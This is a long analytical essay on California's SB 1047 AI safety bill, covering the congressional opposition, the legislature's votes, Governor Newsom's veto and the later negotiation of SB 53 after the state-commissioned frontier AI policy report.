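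Wiener replied that the big developers had already promised the White House, and then an international meeting in Seoul, that they would run safety tests, so they could hardly say testing was impossible. He added that the bill could incorporate improvements in standards over time, and that a legislature that waits for finished standards would never pass anything.

A company's promise to test is a good answer to the claim that testing was impossible, but a weaker one to the worry about liability, because the company can keep that promise by running whatever tests it likes. Under SB 1047, a judge might have had to decide after a disaster whether those tests were good enough. The August change to "reasonable care" helped Wiener's side on this point, since that standard requires less of a company when the science is poorer. This is fair to the developer but does little for the public if the best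 available test misses the danger.

Wiener replied to Pelosi in a statement quoted by The Voice of San Francisco. He called the bill a light-touch measure that required only the basic safety testing every large lab had promised to perform. But the amended bill also required audits, incident reports and checks on cloud customers, which went well beyond testing.

### Hypothetical harms and present ones

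The members also thought that Wiener had picked the wrong dangers. Lofgren saw little scientific evidence for the risk of mass-casualty weapons, and she contrasted it with discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes, which were already hurting people in California. The eight signatories of the August 15 letter told Newsom that the bill was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*.

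One can make this case without dismissing the large risks. Legislators have limited time, and a law aimed at a danger that nobody has measured may restrict useful things without any benefit. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, Lofgren and Eshoo instead wanted federal rules on materials and equipment, which a terrorist would still need after getting instructions from a chatbot. Such rules would work whichever model the terrorist had used, including one built abroad.

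Wiener rejected the word "existential". He wrote that SB 1047 was about "very tangible" dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks, not about the Terminator. The bill's definition of critical harm mostly supports him, since it did not require a threat to humanity's survival. But it also covered enormous damage by a model acting with little human oversight, which is at least similar to the scenario he rejected.

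As evidence, he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named such weapons as a potential risk of their models. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Gandhi cited a study in which researchers turned GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, into a system with rudimentary abilities to hack websites. These examples concern what models could do or might soon do. Lofgren was asking for evidence of harm, and there was none for catastrophes because none had happened. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the facts than about whether a legislature should act on warnings. Waiting for data is sensible when a harm is small and frequent, but much less so when the first incident could kill thousands of people.

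The physical controls that Lofgren and Eshoo proposed are a serious alternative for guarding against biological weapons, and they are compatible with a law like SB 1047. They would do nothing to prevent a cyberattack, which requires only computers.

Wiener answered the objection about present harms by saying that Congress tends to bundle proposals on one subject into a single large law, while Sacramento considers bills one at a time, so nobody should expect one bill to cover everything. The legislature had begun the session with more than 50 bills on AI, and about 30 were still under consideration. He listed nine, on subjects including election deepfakes, revenge porn, automated decisions and the labeling of synthetic content, and said that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills on present harms. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (2024) also answered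 the members by pointing to the good bills on immediate problems. Gandhi agreed that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes or misinformation, and said his group was working on those as well.

Lofgren and Eshoo did not withdraw the argument on August 19 and still preferred a targeted approach to scams and nonconsensual pornography. But given Wiener's list, it is hard to see why those problems counted against SB 1047 in particular.

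### Open models and universities

Supporters of the bill had the most trouble answering the argument about open-weight models. Lofgren observed that small companies had access to advanced models because bigger companies gave them away. Meta was the best-known example. A company earns little directly from a model it gives away, so it may stop if doing so carries even a modest legal risk, and the startups and laboratories that rely on the model would lose the most. Lofgren also cited the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had just studied the risks of open weights and recommended that the government monitor them but not restrict access for the time being.

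Li (2024) had made the same case a day earlier, on August 6, in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, and extended it to universities. Li co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. She argued that the bill would make a developer liable when others misused its model, though nobody can predict every use, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs". She said the bill's "kill switch" would deter people from building on open models, since a program they depended on might be deleted. Academic research would suffer in turn, she argued, because computer science students learn by studying models whose weights are available. She called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. She wrote that she was not against regulation and offered to work with Wiener on a better law.

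Lofgren also made the kill switch argument, and both of them were wrong about it. Wiener told Lofgren on August 11 that the shutdown duty did not extend to copies that other people had downloaded, and the amended text confirms this. She also worried that no entrepreneur would build on a model the developer could turn off. That worry applies to models that companies run on their own servers, but companies can already shut those down, and many entrepreneurs build on them anyway.

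The bill posed little risk to the budding coders Li mentioned, because it was aimed at developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open reply, Marcus pointed out that the bill required reasonable safeguards against a short list of very serious harms, not foresight of every use of a model. The eight members made a similar mistake when they told Newsom that it was unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do", which the bill did not require. They made a better point when they added that a developer can hardly vouch for what its users do without intruding on their privacy.

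Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but she feared that they would cross it if the government ever funded academic AI on the scale she wanted. A university that could spend $100 million training one model could probably also afford to write a safety protocol. Her stronger argument was that the bill could indirectly hurt universities by reducing the supply of open models for students and researchers. That argument depends on how much liability the companies that release those models would have faced.

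Gandhi answered that responsibility would pass to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model. This addresses only part of the objection, because the people an open developer has most reason to fear will spend far less than that, and the developer might still have been held responsible for what they did. The members were right that the bill gave companies a reason to keep their best models closed, though Lofgren went too far in predicting that developers would stop releasing them.

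Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, shared the worry. He told Roll Call that the bill was like telling people never to produce raw materials that someone might use to make something dangerous. Mozilla presents itself as one of the small players that depend on open software, so the objection also came from outside Big Tech.

Gandhi also argued that CalCompute would help academics and open-source developers by giving them their own computing power. Lofgren and Eshoo liked the idea but noted that nobody had said where the money would come from. Their concern was justified, since the enrolled bill promised only a plan.

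Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the bill could hurt competition. Its supporters often said that only a few giant companies would have to comply. The two members replied that this was a danger, because a handful of regulated companies can gain influence over the regulator and use it to keep out rivals. This has happened in other industries. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the bill would crush small firms. The letter's remedy, a way for small firms to comply safely with the same requirements as large ones, would also have meant more regulation of startups.

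AI experts disagreed about SB 1047, though Pelosi's statement, which introduced Li as California's top AI academic, could leave the impression that they were all on one side. On the day of Lofgren's letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, had described the bill as "the bare minimum for effective regulation" of AI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work behind today's AI systems. Bengio (2024) also answered Li in Fortune on August 15, saying that he had enormous respect for her scientific work but disagreed with her about the bill.

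### Whether companies would leave

California's economy depends heavily on technology companies, and Lofgren warned that they might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". She cited Meta's recent decision not to release some of its advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that the eight signatories repeated the warning to Newsom.

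Wiener replied that people had also predicted California's privacy law would drive companies away, and that the state was still the center of the industry. He wrote that moving would not help a company anyway, because the bill applied to developers that did business in California, wherever they were based. To avoid the bill, a company would have to stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley's economy and did not expect reasonable regulation to drive the industry away.

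This answers the threat to incorporate in another state, but it is a weaker answer to Lofgren's example. Meta kept doing business in Europe and withheld particular models there, even though Europe is a bigger market than California. Still, withholding models would have helped a company less under SB 1047. The duties began before training, so a developer that did business in California would have owed most of them even if it never offered the finished model to Californians.

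Lofgren and Eshoo argued that if California discouraged companies from publishing dangerous models, someone in another state could still publish one, and Californians could download it immediately. Wiener's reply also answers this objection for American companies, because nearly all the big ones do business in California. It does not answer it for foreign developers with no business in the state, though a federal law would have trouble reaching them too.

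### Congress or Sacramento

The last argument, that California should leave the matter to the federal government, was the hardest to answer with the text of the bill because it would apply to almost any state law on frontier models. Lofgren and Eshoo pointed out that they had often defended California's laws, including its privacy rules and its special powers under the Clean Air Act, against attempts in Congress to override them. They said the state should give way in this case because the United States was competing with China, AI crossed every border, and only the federal government could negotiate with other countries about it. They also described the science committee's record: fifteen hearings since 2019 that dealt largely with AI risks, and a 2020 law that led NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing them. Pelosi mentioned a bipartisan task force, led by two Californians, that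 was still at work.

Wiener replied, as he usually did, that Congress had passed no major technology law in decades apart from the TikTok ban. Gandhi argued that if the members thought states should stay out, they could use Congress's constitutional power to preempt SB 1047 with a federal law on the same risks, and did not need to ask a governor for a veto.

It's a strong reply. Hearings and voluntary frameworks show that Congress was paying attention, but they bind nobody. The members were asking California to defer to a federal law that did not exist and for which they offered no date. They could fairly say that a bad state law might become the national standard by default, since every large developer would have to obey it, but that is a reason to improve the state law or pass a federal one sooner.

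Newsom vetoed the bill, and Lofgren praised him for it the same day. She repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level and said that Congress and the administration were both "moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI, soon wrote to Pelosi and others who had sought the veto, asking them to pass the whistleblower protections they had said they supported (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

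### The members' motives

Supporters of the bill suspected that the nine also had unstated reasons, most obviously that Lofgren, Khanna and Eshoo represented San Jose, Santa Clara and Palo Alto, in the middle of Silicon Valley. KQED reported that proponents of AI had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to help kill the bill, and GovTech noted that the August 15 letter seemed to echo Meta and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

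Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their staff talked constantly with companies of all sizes, open-source developers and venture capitalists, as well as academics, civil society groups and federal agencies. Two days after Lofgren's first letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) thanked her and joined the opposition in very similar words, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited both her and Khanna to Newsom. This shows that lobbyists borrowed from members of Congress, but not that they wrote the members' letters.

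Donations are weaker evidence of why these Democrats opposed SB 1047 than they appear to be. Politicians from Silicon Valley raise money from people who work there, and would do so whatever they thought of the bill. A representative from San Jose also has a reason to care about technology companies even without donations, since their employees vote for her. Eshoo and Cárdenas were retiring that year and had no further House campaigns to pay for. Five of the eight who signed the letter to Newsom came from outside the Bay Area.

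Li's interests were more specific. She had founded a startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024). Lovely, in *With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy*, complained that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress had mentioned the company when they presented her views, or that one of its backers was Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's firm. Her op-ed does introduce her only as a computer scientist known as the "Godmother of AI", and readers should have been told about the company. The bill probably would not have covered World Labs, which would have had to spend nearly half of that money on computing for a single model. Her argument about the kill switch was wrong for reasons unrelated to her funding.

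Pelosi's investments drew suspicion too. Her husband, Paul, trades shares in large technology companies, and she has to disclose the trades. She therefore had a financial interest in how those companies fared, but that doesn't prove it motivated her opposition, and it would have been a poor reason to fight SB 1047. The bill's penalties would have been negligible for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Uncapped damages after a catastrophe could have cost far more, but the catastrophe itself would presumably have worried shareholders more than the damages.

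Politico reported the suggestion that Pelosi had attacked Wiener's bill because of her House seat. People in San Francisco expected him to run for it when she retired, and thought he might then face her daughter Christine. Pelosi denied that motive on the radio on August 29, as KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reported. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of Politico. She said she did not want California going down a bad path on something so serious, and that it had "nothing to do with elections".

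Wiener's ambition and the talk about Pelosi's daughter were real, but the theory that they moved Pelosi to act is inferred from the timing. It could also explain only Pelosi's opposition, and she was the last of the nine House Democrats to speak. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener's, also asked for more work on the bill, though she had no similar family interest. Pelosi's statement relied on the views of Lofgren, whose committee covered AI, and a famous Stanford scientist, as one would expect from a party leader deferring to people who knew the subject better. But she might have written the same statement to damage her daughter's rival, so her motive can't be determined from the text.

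## The legislature's vote and Newsom's veto

Nine House Democrats had publicly opposed SB 1047, but the California legislature passed it, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly on August 28, 2024, and by 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, a day before his deadline to act.

### The votes

The California Legislature's record of the bill shows hardly any opposition until the summer:

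| Date in 2024 | Who voted | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
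| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

The Senate first voted on the bill in May, before most of the industry had noticed it. The floor discussion lasted four minutes, compared with 15 in the Assembly in August, according to the hearing list in CalMatters' *SB 1047*. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that seven senators did not vote in May. Republicans may have avoided taking a side at first. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records that in the Senate Appropriations Committee, five days before the floor vote, all five Democrats voted yes and neither Republican voted.

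Both parties split in the Assembly. The 48 votes in favor came from 46 Democrats and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. Seven Democrats and nine Republicans voted no (California State Assembly, *Assembly Journal*, 2024).

News reports gave other totals. KQED reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 9 in one place and 41 to 16 in another. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly, so reporters probably noted the tally when the bill reached that number, before other members had added their votes. LegiScan's *Comments* page similarly lists the last Senate vote as 29 to 9, one vote short of the final count.

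The bill needed 41 yes votes to pass the Assembly, so the 15 members who did not vote had the same effect as if they had voted no. The Assembly would have needed 54 votes to override a veto, six more than the bill got.

State Democrats backed a bill that prominent federal Democrats from the same places disliked, and the reason isn't obvious. Closeness to the companies doesn't explain it. Ash Kalra of San Jose and Marc Berman, whose district includes Palo Alto, voted yes, while Evan Low, whose district includes Cupertino, voted no. Speaker Robert Rivas, whom Lofgren and Eshoo had asked to reject the bill, voted for it.

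A better explanation is that the House members thought Congress should handle the matter, an argument with little appeal to state legislators. The legislature had also endorsed the Asilomar Principles in 2018, long before Wiener's bill. These 23 guidelines, which researchers had written the year before, include recognizing that AI's risks could be catastrophic. And by August the legislators were voting on a text they had partly written. For example, the staff of the State Assembly's privacy committee drafted the June amendments that let the state update the compute thresholds.

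Wiener also chaired the Senate Budget Committee, which gave legislators who wanted money for their districts a reason to stay on good terms with him, though nobody has shown that this changed a vote. It probably mattered more that Newsom was expected to make the real decision, so a Democrat in the Assembly could vote for AI safety and leave him to deal with the companies.

### The two coalitions

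Most of the companies that would have had to comply with SB 1047 opposed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. So did Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in startups. The main exceptions among AI developers were Anthropic, which had decided by late August that the bill would probably do more good than harm, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds large models.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 was awkward because Sam Altman, its chief executive, had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The company said it would rather have federal rules. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, proposed testing this by asking whether OpenAI would support the same bill if Congress passed it and federal agencies enforced it. If not, OpenAI's objection was to the duties themselves.

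The trade associations spoke for a wider group of companies than the labs did, mostly ones that the bill did not directly regulate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI to increase their profits, and that the bill would discourage them from building on open models. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a letter from eight groups, including the Bay Area Council and NetChoice, who called the harms the bill aimed to prevent "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". The economic damage was also a prediction, since nobody had yet had to comply with the bill.

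In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups asked Assembly members to imagine a law that made engine designers guarantee that nobody could ever build a dangerous car with their engine. The comparison is poor because the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The coalition also complained that the definition of critical harm covered automated phishing campaigns, but it could have covered them only if they did catastrophic damage.

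The coalition had a better point about the identity checks on cloud customers. Some customers might have chosen a foreign provider that didn't check identities, which would have taken business from American providers and defeated the purpose of the checks.

The bill's supporters had less money at stake. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, all advocacy groups, sponsored it. Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, wanted a law "with real teeth". Some employees of the big labs supported the bill, though most of their employers did not. Musk called it "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass it. He had long argued for regulating AI. He was also a rival of OpenAI, but the bill would have applied equally to his own company. Wiener told KQED that he and Musk were not fans of each other.

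More than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The signers, who included Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes and Fran Drescher, the president of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, asked him to stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". SB 1047 did not address the use of AI to imitate actors, so the signers had no obvious professional stake in it. Chamber of Progress responded to the campaign for the bill with an AI-generated rock song urging Newsom to "veto the chains that hold us down".

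Justin Kloczko, who follows technology for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, wrote in *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* that Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Anthropic had all lobbied Newsom's office to kill the bill. He gave no spending figures, so readers can't tell from his list how large the campaign was. He was also unfair to Anthropic, which leaned in favor of the bill in its last letter to Newsom.

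Both camps claimed to speak for the public. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Wiener's office, cites "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in repeated polls, with even stronger support among tech workers. It does not give percentages for the bill or identify the polls' funders, samples or questions.

Those details matter because few voters had read the bill. Wiener's office described SB 1047 as a set of common-sense safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which almost anyone would support. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would hold developers liable for harm done by strangers, which sounds much worse. A pollster could get a majority for or against the bill by choosing which description to read. The same press release cites a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority.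 That survey measured concern about safety rather than support for the bill, which Li opposed even though she shared much of that concern.

### The veto message

Newsom explained his veto in a letter of about three pages to the State Senate, and much of it matched Wiener's position. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also rejected the House Democrats' main argument, writing that a law for California alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He objected to the approach SB 1047 took.

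Newsom's first objection was that the bill used computing power and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as large ones, or more so. The California Chamber of Commerce had made the same complaint five weeks earlier, when it called the bill both too broad and too narrow.

The California State Assembly's analysts had noticed this problem in June. The best models of the time had been trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold, and the analysts thought it possible, though unlikely, that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. They also thought models above the threshold might prove harmless, and noted that the European Union's comparable threshold was ten times lower. They were more worried about fine-tuning. Leaked figures, which they treated with caution, suggested that OpenAI had trained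 GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Yet OpenAI's own guidance implied that about 200,000 tokens of extra training, or 65 million times less text, could start to change a model's behavior, so someone could alter a model considerably with very little computing power.

The amendments the staff wrote in response meet part of Newsom's objection. He wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology, and updating the compute thresholds every year would have helped. But the fixed $100 million minimum would still have left out a cheap model specialized in, say, dangerous biology, a gap Newsom was right to point out.

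It's less clear that the gap justified a veto. The threshold only determined which developers had to assess what their models could actually do, and that assessment is close to the evaluation of "actual risks" that Newsom said he wanted. To apply that evaluation to models of every size, the state would have had to require testing from startups and universities, which opponents said they were protecting. The veto also left small models as unregulated as before.

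Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and former Google executive, had made a similar argument to KQED, calling it a fundamental mistake to regulate the technology instead of its harmful applications.

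Regulating AI according to how it is used makes sense for many harms. A model that screens job applicants can discriminate, for example, while one that writes limericks probably can't. But the same general-purpose model can write limericks for one person and help another design a pathogen, and the second person won't disclose that use. *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a post by the blogger thezvi, argued that Newsom's approach would let companies develop such systems unsafely and then restrict what people did with them, with no way to enforce the restrictions. He was right about the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed, which depend on what a model is able to do.

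The complaint about basic functions also does not fit how the bill worked, because the bill placed its duties on the developer, once for each model. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill, and the developer would not have needed a separate protocol for shops.

Newsom also feared that a law covering only the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security". He offered no evidence that it would. The bill's official title, which began "Safe and Secure", may have been too reassuring, but developers would have had to publish their protocols and audit reports, so the public could have judged their precautions. Any law that addresses part of a problem carries this risk, including the narrower AI bills Newsom signed that month. Wiener replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with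 "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

Finally, Newsom wrote that a law must rest on evidence, and that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain the phrase, but presumably meant a study of how fast models were improving and in what ways. He pointed to better-founded work already under way, such as guidance the federal AI Safety Institute was writing and his own administration's study of threats to California's infrastructure.

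Wiener called the charge that the bill lacked evidence "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. That is a weak answer, because experts can write a law without evidence. He could have said that the bill's testing and reporting rules would have produced much of the missing evidence. In 2024 the companies held most of the information about what their models could do, and the state had no general power to make them share it. Still, Newsom had a reasonable point about order, since a state can require companies to disclose what they know and study the results before deciding what to punish.

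In his reply, collected by his office, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can be too strict with one group of companies while ignoring another. But they would require opposite amendments, and Newsom did not say which he would have accepted.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom may simply have believed what he wrote. He had told the audience at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, that he wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness". Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill* reported that on the day of the veto he signed SB 896, which has the state's Office of Emergency Services assess AI's threat to infrastructure and the risk of mass casualties. Signing it suggests that he took these dangers seriously.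 He also announced a group of experts, including Li, to help write better regulation.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his objection to the threshold can't by itself explain the veto. SB 53 relies on disclosure, which fits his stated wish to have evidence first.

There are also signs that Newsom had no settled view. In September he told the Los Angeles Times that the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". Wiener said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. When Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks two days before he vetoed SB 1047, he said his office had offered several rounds of amendments. He made no such claim about SB 1047. Wiener had cut back the bill in August largely to improve its chances with legislators and the governor, and he seems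 to have been guessing at what Newsom wanted.

Many supporters attributed the veto to industry pressure. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry. The companies certainly tried to persuade Newsom, and some of what he wrote resembles what they had told legislators. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to using size as a measure of risk, and had pointed out that California was home to 35 of the 50 leading AI companies. Newsom made the same objection and gave the number as 32. But critics of all kinds were using these arguments by September, and Newsom could have found them convincing without owing anybody a favor. California also faced a large budget deficit, which gave any governor reason to worry about losing an industry that pays a lot of tax.

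Consumer Watchdog saw a pattern in Newsom's vetoes. That year he vetoed four other technology bills that TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had also opposed. The bills covered children's data, browser privacy settings and driverless vehicles. This is suggestive, but a list of vetoes alone doesn't show how often he signed bills the industry disliked. He approved 17 AI bills in the same period, including one that requires developers to disclose the data they use to train their systems.

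Opposition from House Democrats, including Pelosi and Lofgren, meant Newsom could present the veto as one side of an argument among Democrats. If only Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had been on his side, vetoing a bill that 46 Assembly Democrats supported would have made him look like a servant of big business. Roll Call wrote that he acted "at the urging of an eclectic mix of critics" that included members of Congress, and ran a photograph of him sitting with Lofgren at the Democratic convention a few days after she had asked him for a veto. However, he did not cite any of the House Democrats, and he disagreed with them about whether California should act at all. Their opposition to the bill probably made the veto politically easier, but there is no evidence that it changed his mind.

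The theory that Newsom vetoed the bill with a presidential run in mind has the least support. People had long expected him to run, and a candidate would want donations from Silicon Valley. But a Democratic candidate would also want donations from Hollywood, where more than 125 people had just signed a letter supporting the bill. Few voters would have chosen a president because of SB 1047. Newsom may well have considered how the decision would look in a national campaign, but that consideration did not clearly favor a veto.

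## How the second bill was negotiated, from the veto to September 2025

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three people to advise California on governing frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had attacked the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Without waiting for their advice, Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Until July the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, two parts of SB 1047 that even Lofgren had liked.

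The Senate passed this small bill 37 to 0 on May 28. The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about regulating frontier developers, because Wiener added those rules later, in the Assembly, after the experts had reported. By the summer of 2025 he no longer had to guess what Newsom would accept, because he could work from a long report that Newsom had commissioned.

### The expert group's report

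The group published a draft in March, received more than 60 comments and finished on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) does not argue for or against any particular bill. It offers principles that legislators could use, and it leaves out AI's effects on jobs and the environment. People from both sides of the fight over SB 1047 had read the draft. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both signed a letter supporting that bill.

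Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and Lofgren had said there was little evidence of catastrophic risk. Bommasani and colleagues took a broad view of evidence. They wrote that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do terrible harm without watching one explode, and that policymakers can also learn from simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries. They added that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

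These test results and company judgments would not have satisfied someone who wanted proof of harm. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy agreed that the evidence was inconclusive and concluded that the state should first make rules that produce more of it.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy centered on transparency. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and were disclosing little of what they knew. In a 2024 index of openness, major developers averaged 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on how they reduce risks and 15 percent on their models' effects after release. The report compared this with the tobacco industry's suppression of research, though it didn't claim that AI companies had the same motives. It called for more disclosure of safety practices, security and pre-release testing, much of which companies already document for their own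 use.

Forced disclosure can violate the First Amendment, a problem Wiener knew from his law on warnings for sugary drinks. The paper advised that courts are more likely to accept a requirement to publish plain facts if it isn't unduly burdensome. It also acknowledged that disclosure alone guarantees nothing, since a company can describe a poor safety plan in great detail.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy therefore took "trust but verify" as its motto and favored having people outside the companies do the verifying. Outside researchers are more numerous and varied than a company's own testers, and have less reason to hope that a model turns out to be safe. But companies' terms of service often forbid this kind of research, so someone who exposes a flaw may be banned or sued. The report supported a legal safe harbor for such researchers, like the protection that people who look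 for security holes in software already have. It also praised third-party audits, but did not draft a requirement for them, and it recorded objections that evaluators still lacked agreed standards.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy modeled its proposal for incident reporting on systems in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could report them voluntarily. The report recommended starting with a short, precise list of reportable events, because agencies in other fields had received so many reports that they missed the important ones. The state would revise the list as it learned more. Relying on a list is in some tension with one purpose of such a system, which is to discover dangers that nobody thought to include.

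The last big question was which companies to cover. A law can set its threshold by the size of the developer, the cost of training, what the model can do or how many people use it. Bommasani and colleagues advised against general measures of company size, since a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, as DeepSeek had done in China. They also advised against using training compute alone, though they thought it could work as an easy first filter. Tests of dangerous abilities fit the purpose better, but a developer only gets the results after training, which is too late for some duties. Whatever threshold legislators chose, Bommasani and colleagues wanted a way to change both its value and what it measured.

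Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the experts' report has no serious discussion of legal liability. This made the report a convenient basis for a second bill, because liability was one of the things companies had fought hardest in the first. But it also means that Wiener and Newsom chose to replace liability with disclosure without a recommendation from the experts.

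### The July expansion and the federal moratorium

Wiener announced the expanded bill on July 9. According to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the largest AI companies would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, except for trade secrets, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. SB 1047 had allowed 72 hours, and Anthropic had unsuccessfully asked for 15 days, so Wiener was conceding this point from the start. The July text also protected contractors who were whistleblowers, required independent audits from 2030 and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. He called the bill "a work in progress".

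In early July, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" that would have stopped states from regulating AI. If that moratorium had become law, California might never have been able to apply the rules Wiener was bargaining over, and the companies could have refused to negotiate. The vote also weakened the argument that California should leave AI regulation to Washington, since the Senate had declined to block state rules and had put no federal rules in place.

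The companies then needed another way to avoid complying with a different law in every state. Transformer reported that they made their case mostly in Wiener's office and complained about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Two provisions of the final bill help with the patchwork. One bars California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves. The other allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of compliance with the state law, if the federal standard is at least as strict.

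No record ties either provision to the moratorium's defeat, but both address the problem the moratorium's supporters said they wanted to solve. Wiener also had reason to compromise, because the danger of federal interference remained. San Francisco Public Press reported that Trump threatened in July to punish states that passed AI laws.

### The late cuts

The Assembly's privacy committee approved the expanded bill 10 to 0 in July. The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills that cost money will advance. On August 29 the chair, Buffy Wicks, read out decisions on 261 bills. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), records her announcing that SB 53 would pass "as amended to strike the third party audit requirement". The same amendment raised the bill's revenue threshold for companies from $100 million to $500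 million.

Wicks described the changes to many other bills that morning, including several of Wiener's, as "author's amendments". She did not say this about SB 53, which suggests that the committee imposed the cut on Wiener. Nobody has said who asked the committee for the cut. Wicks opened the hearing by talking about the state's budget problems, but the companies would presumably have paid for the audit, so saving money is not an obvious reason to drop it.

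The Assembly's analysts later noted that the audits had matched the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Without the audits, Transformer wrote, the bill was more "trust" than "verify", because catching a company that broke its own safety promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

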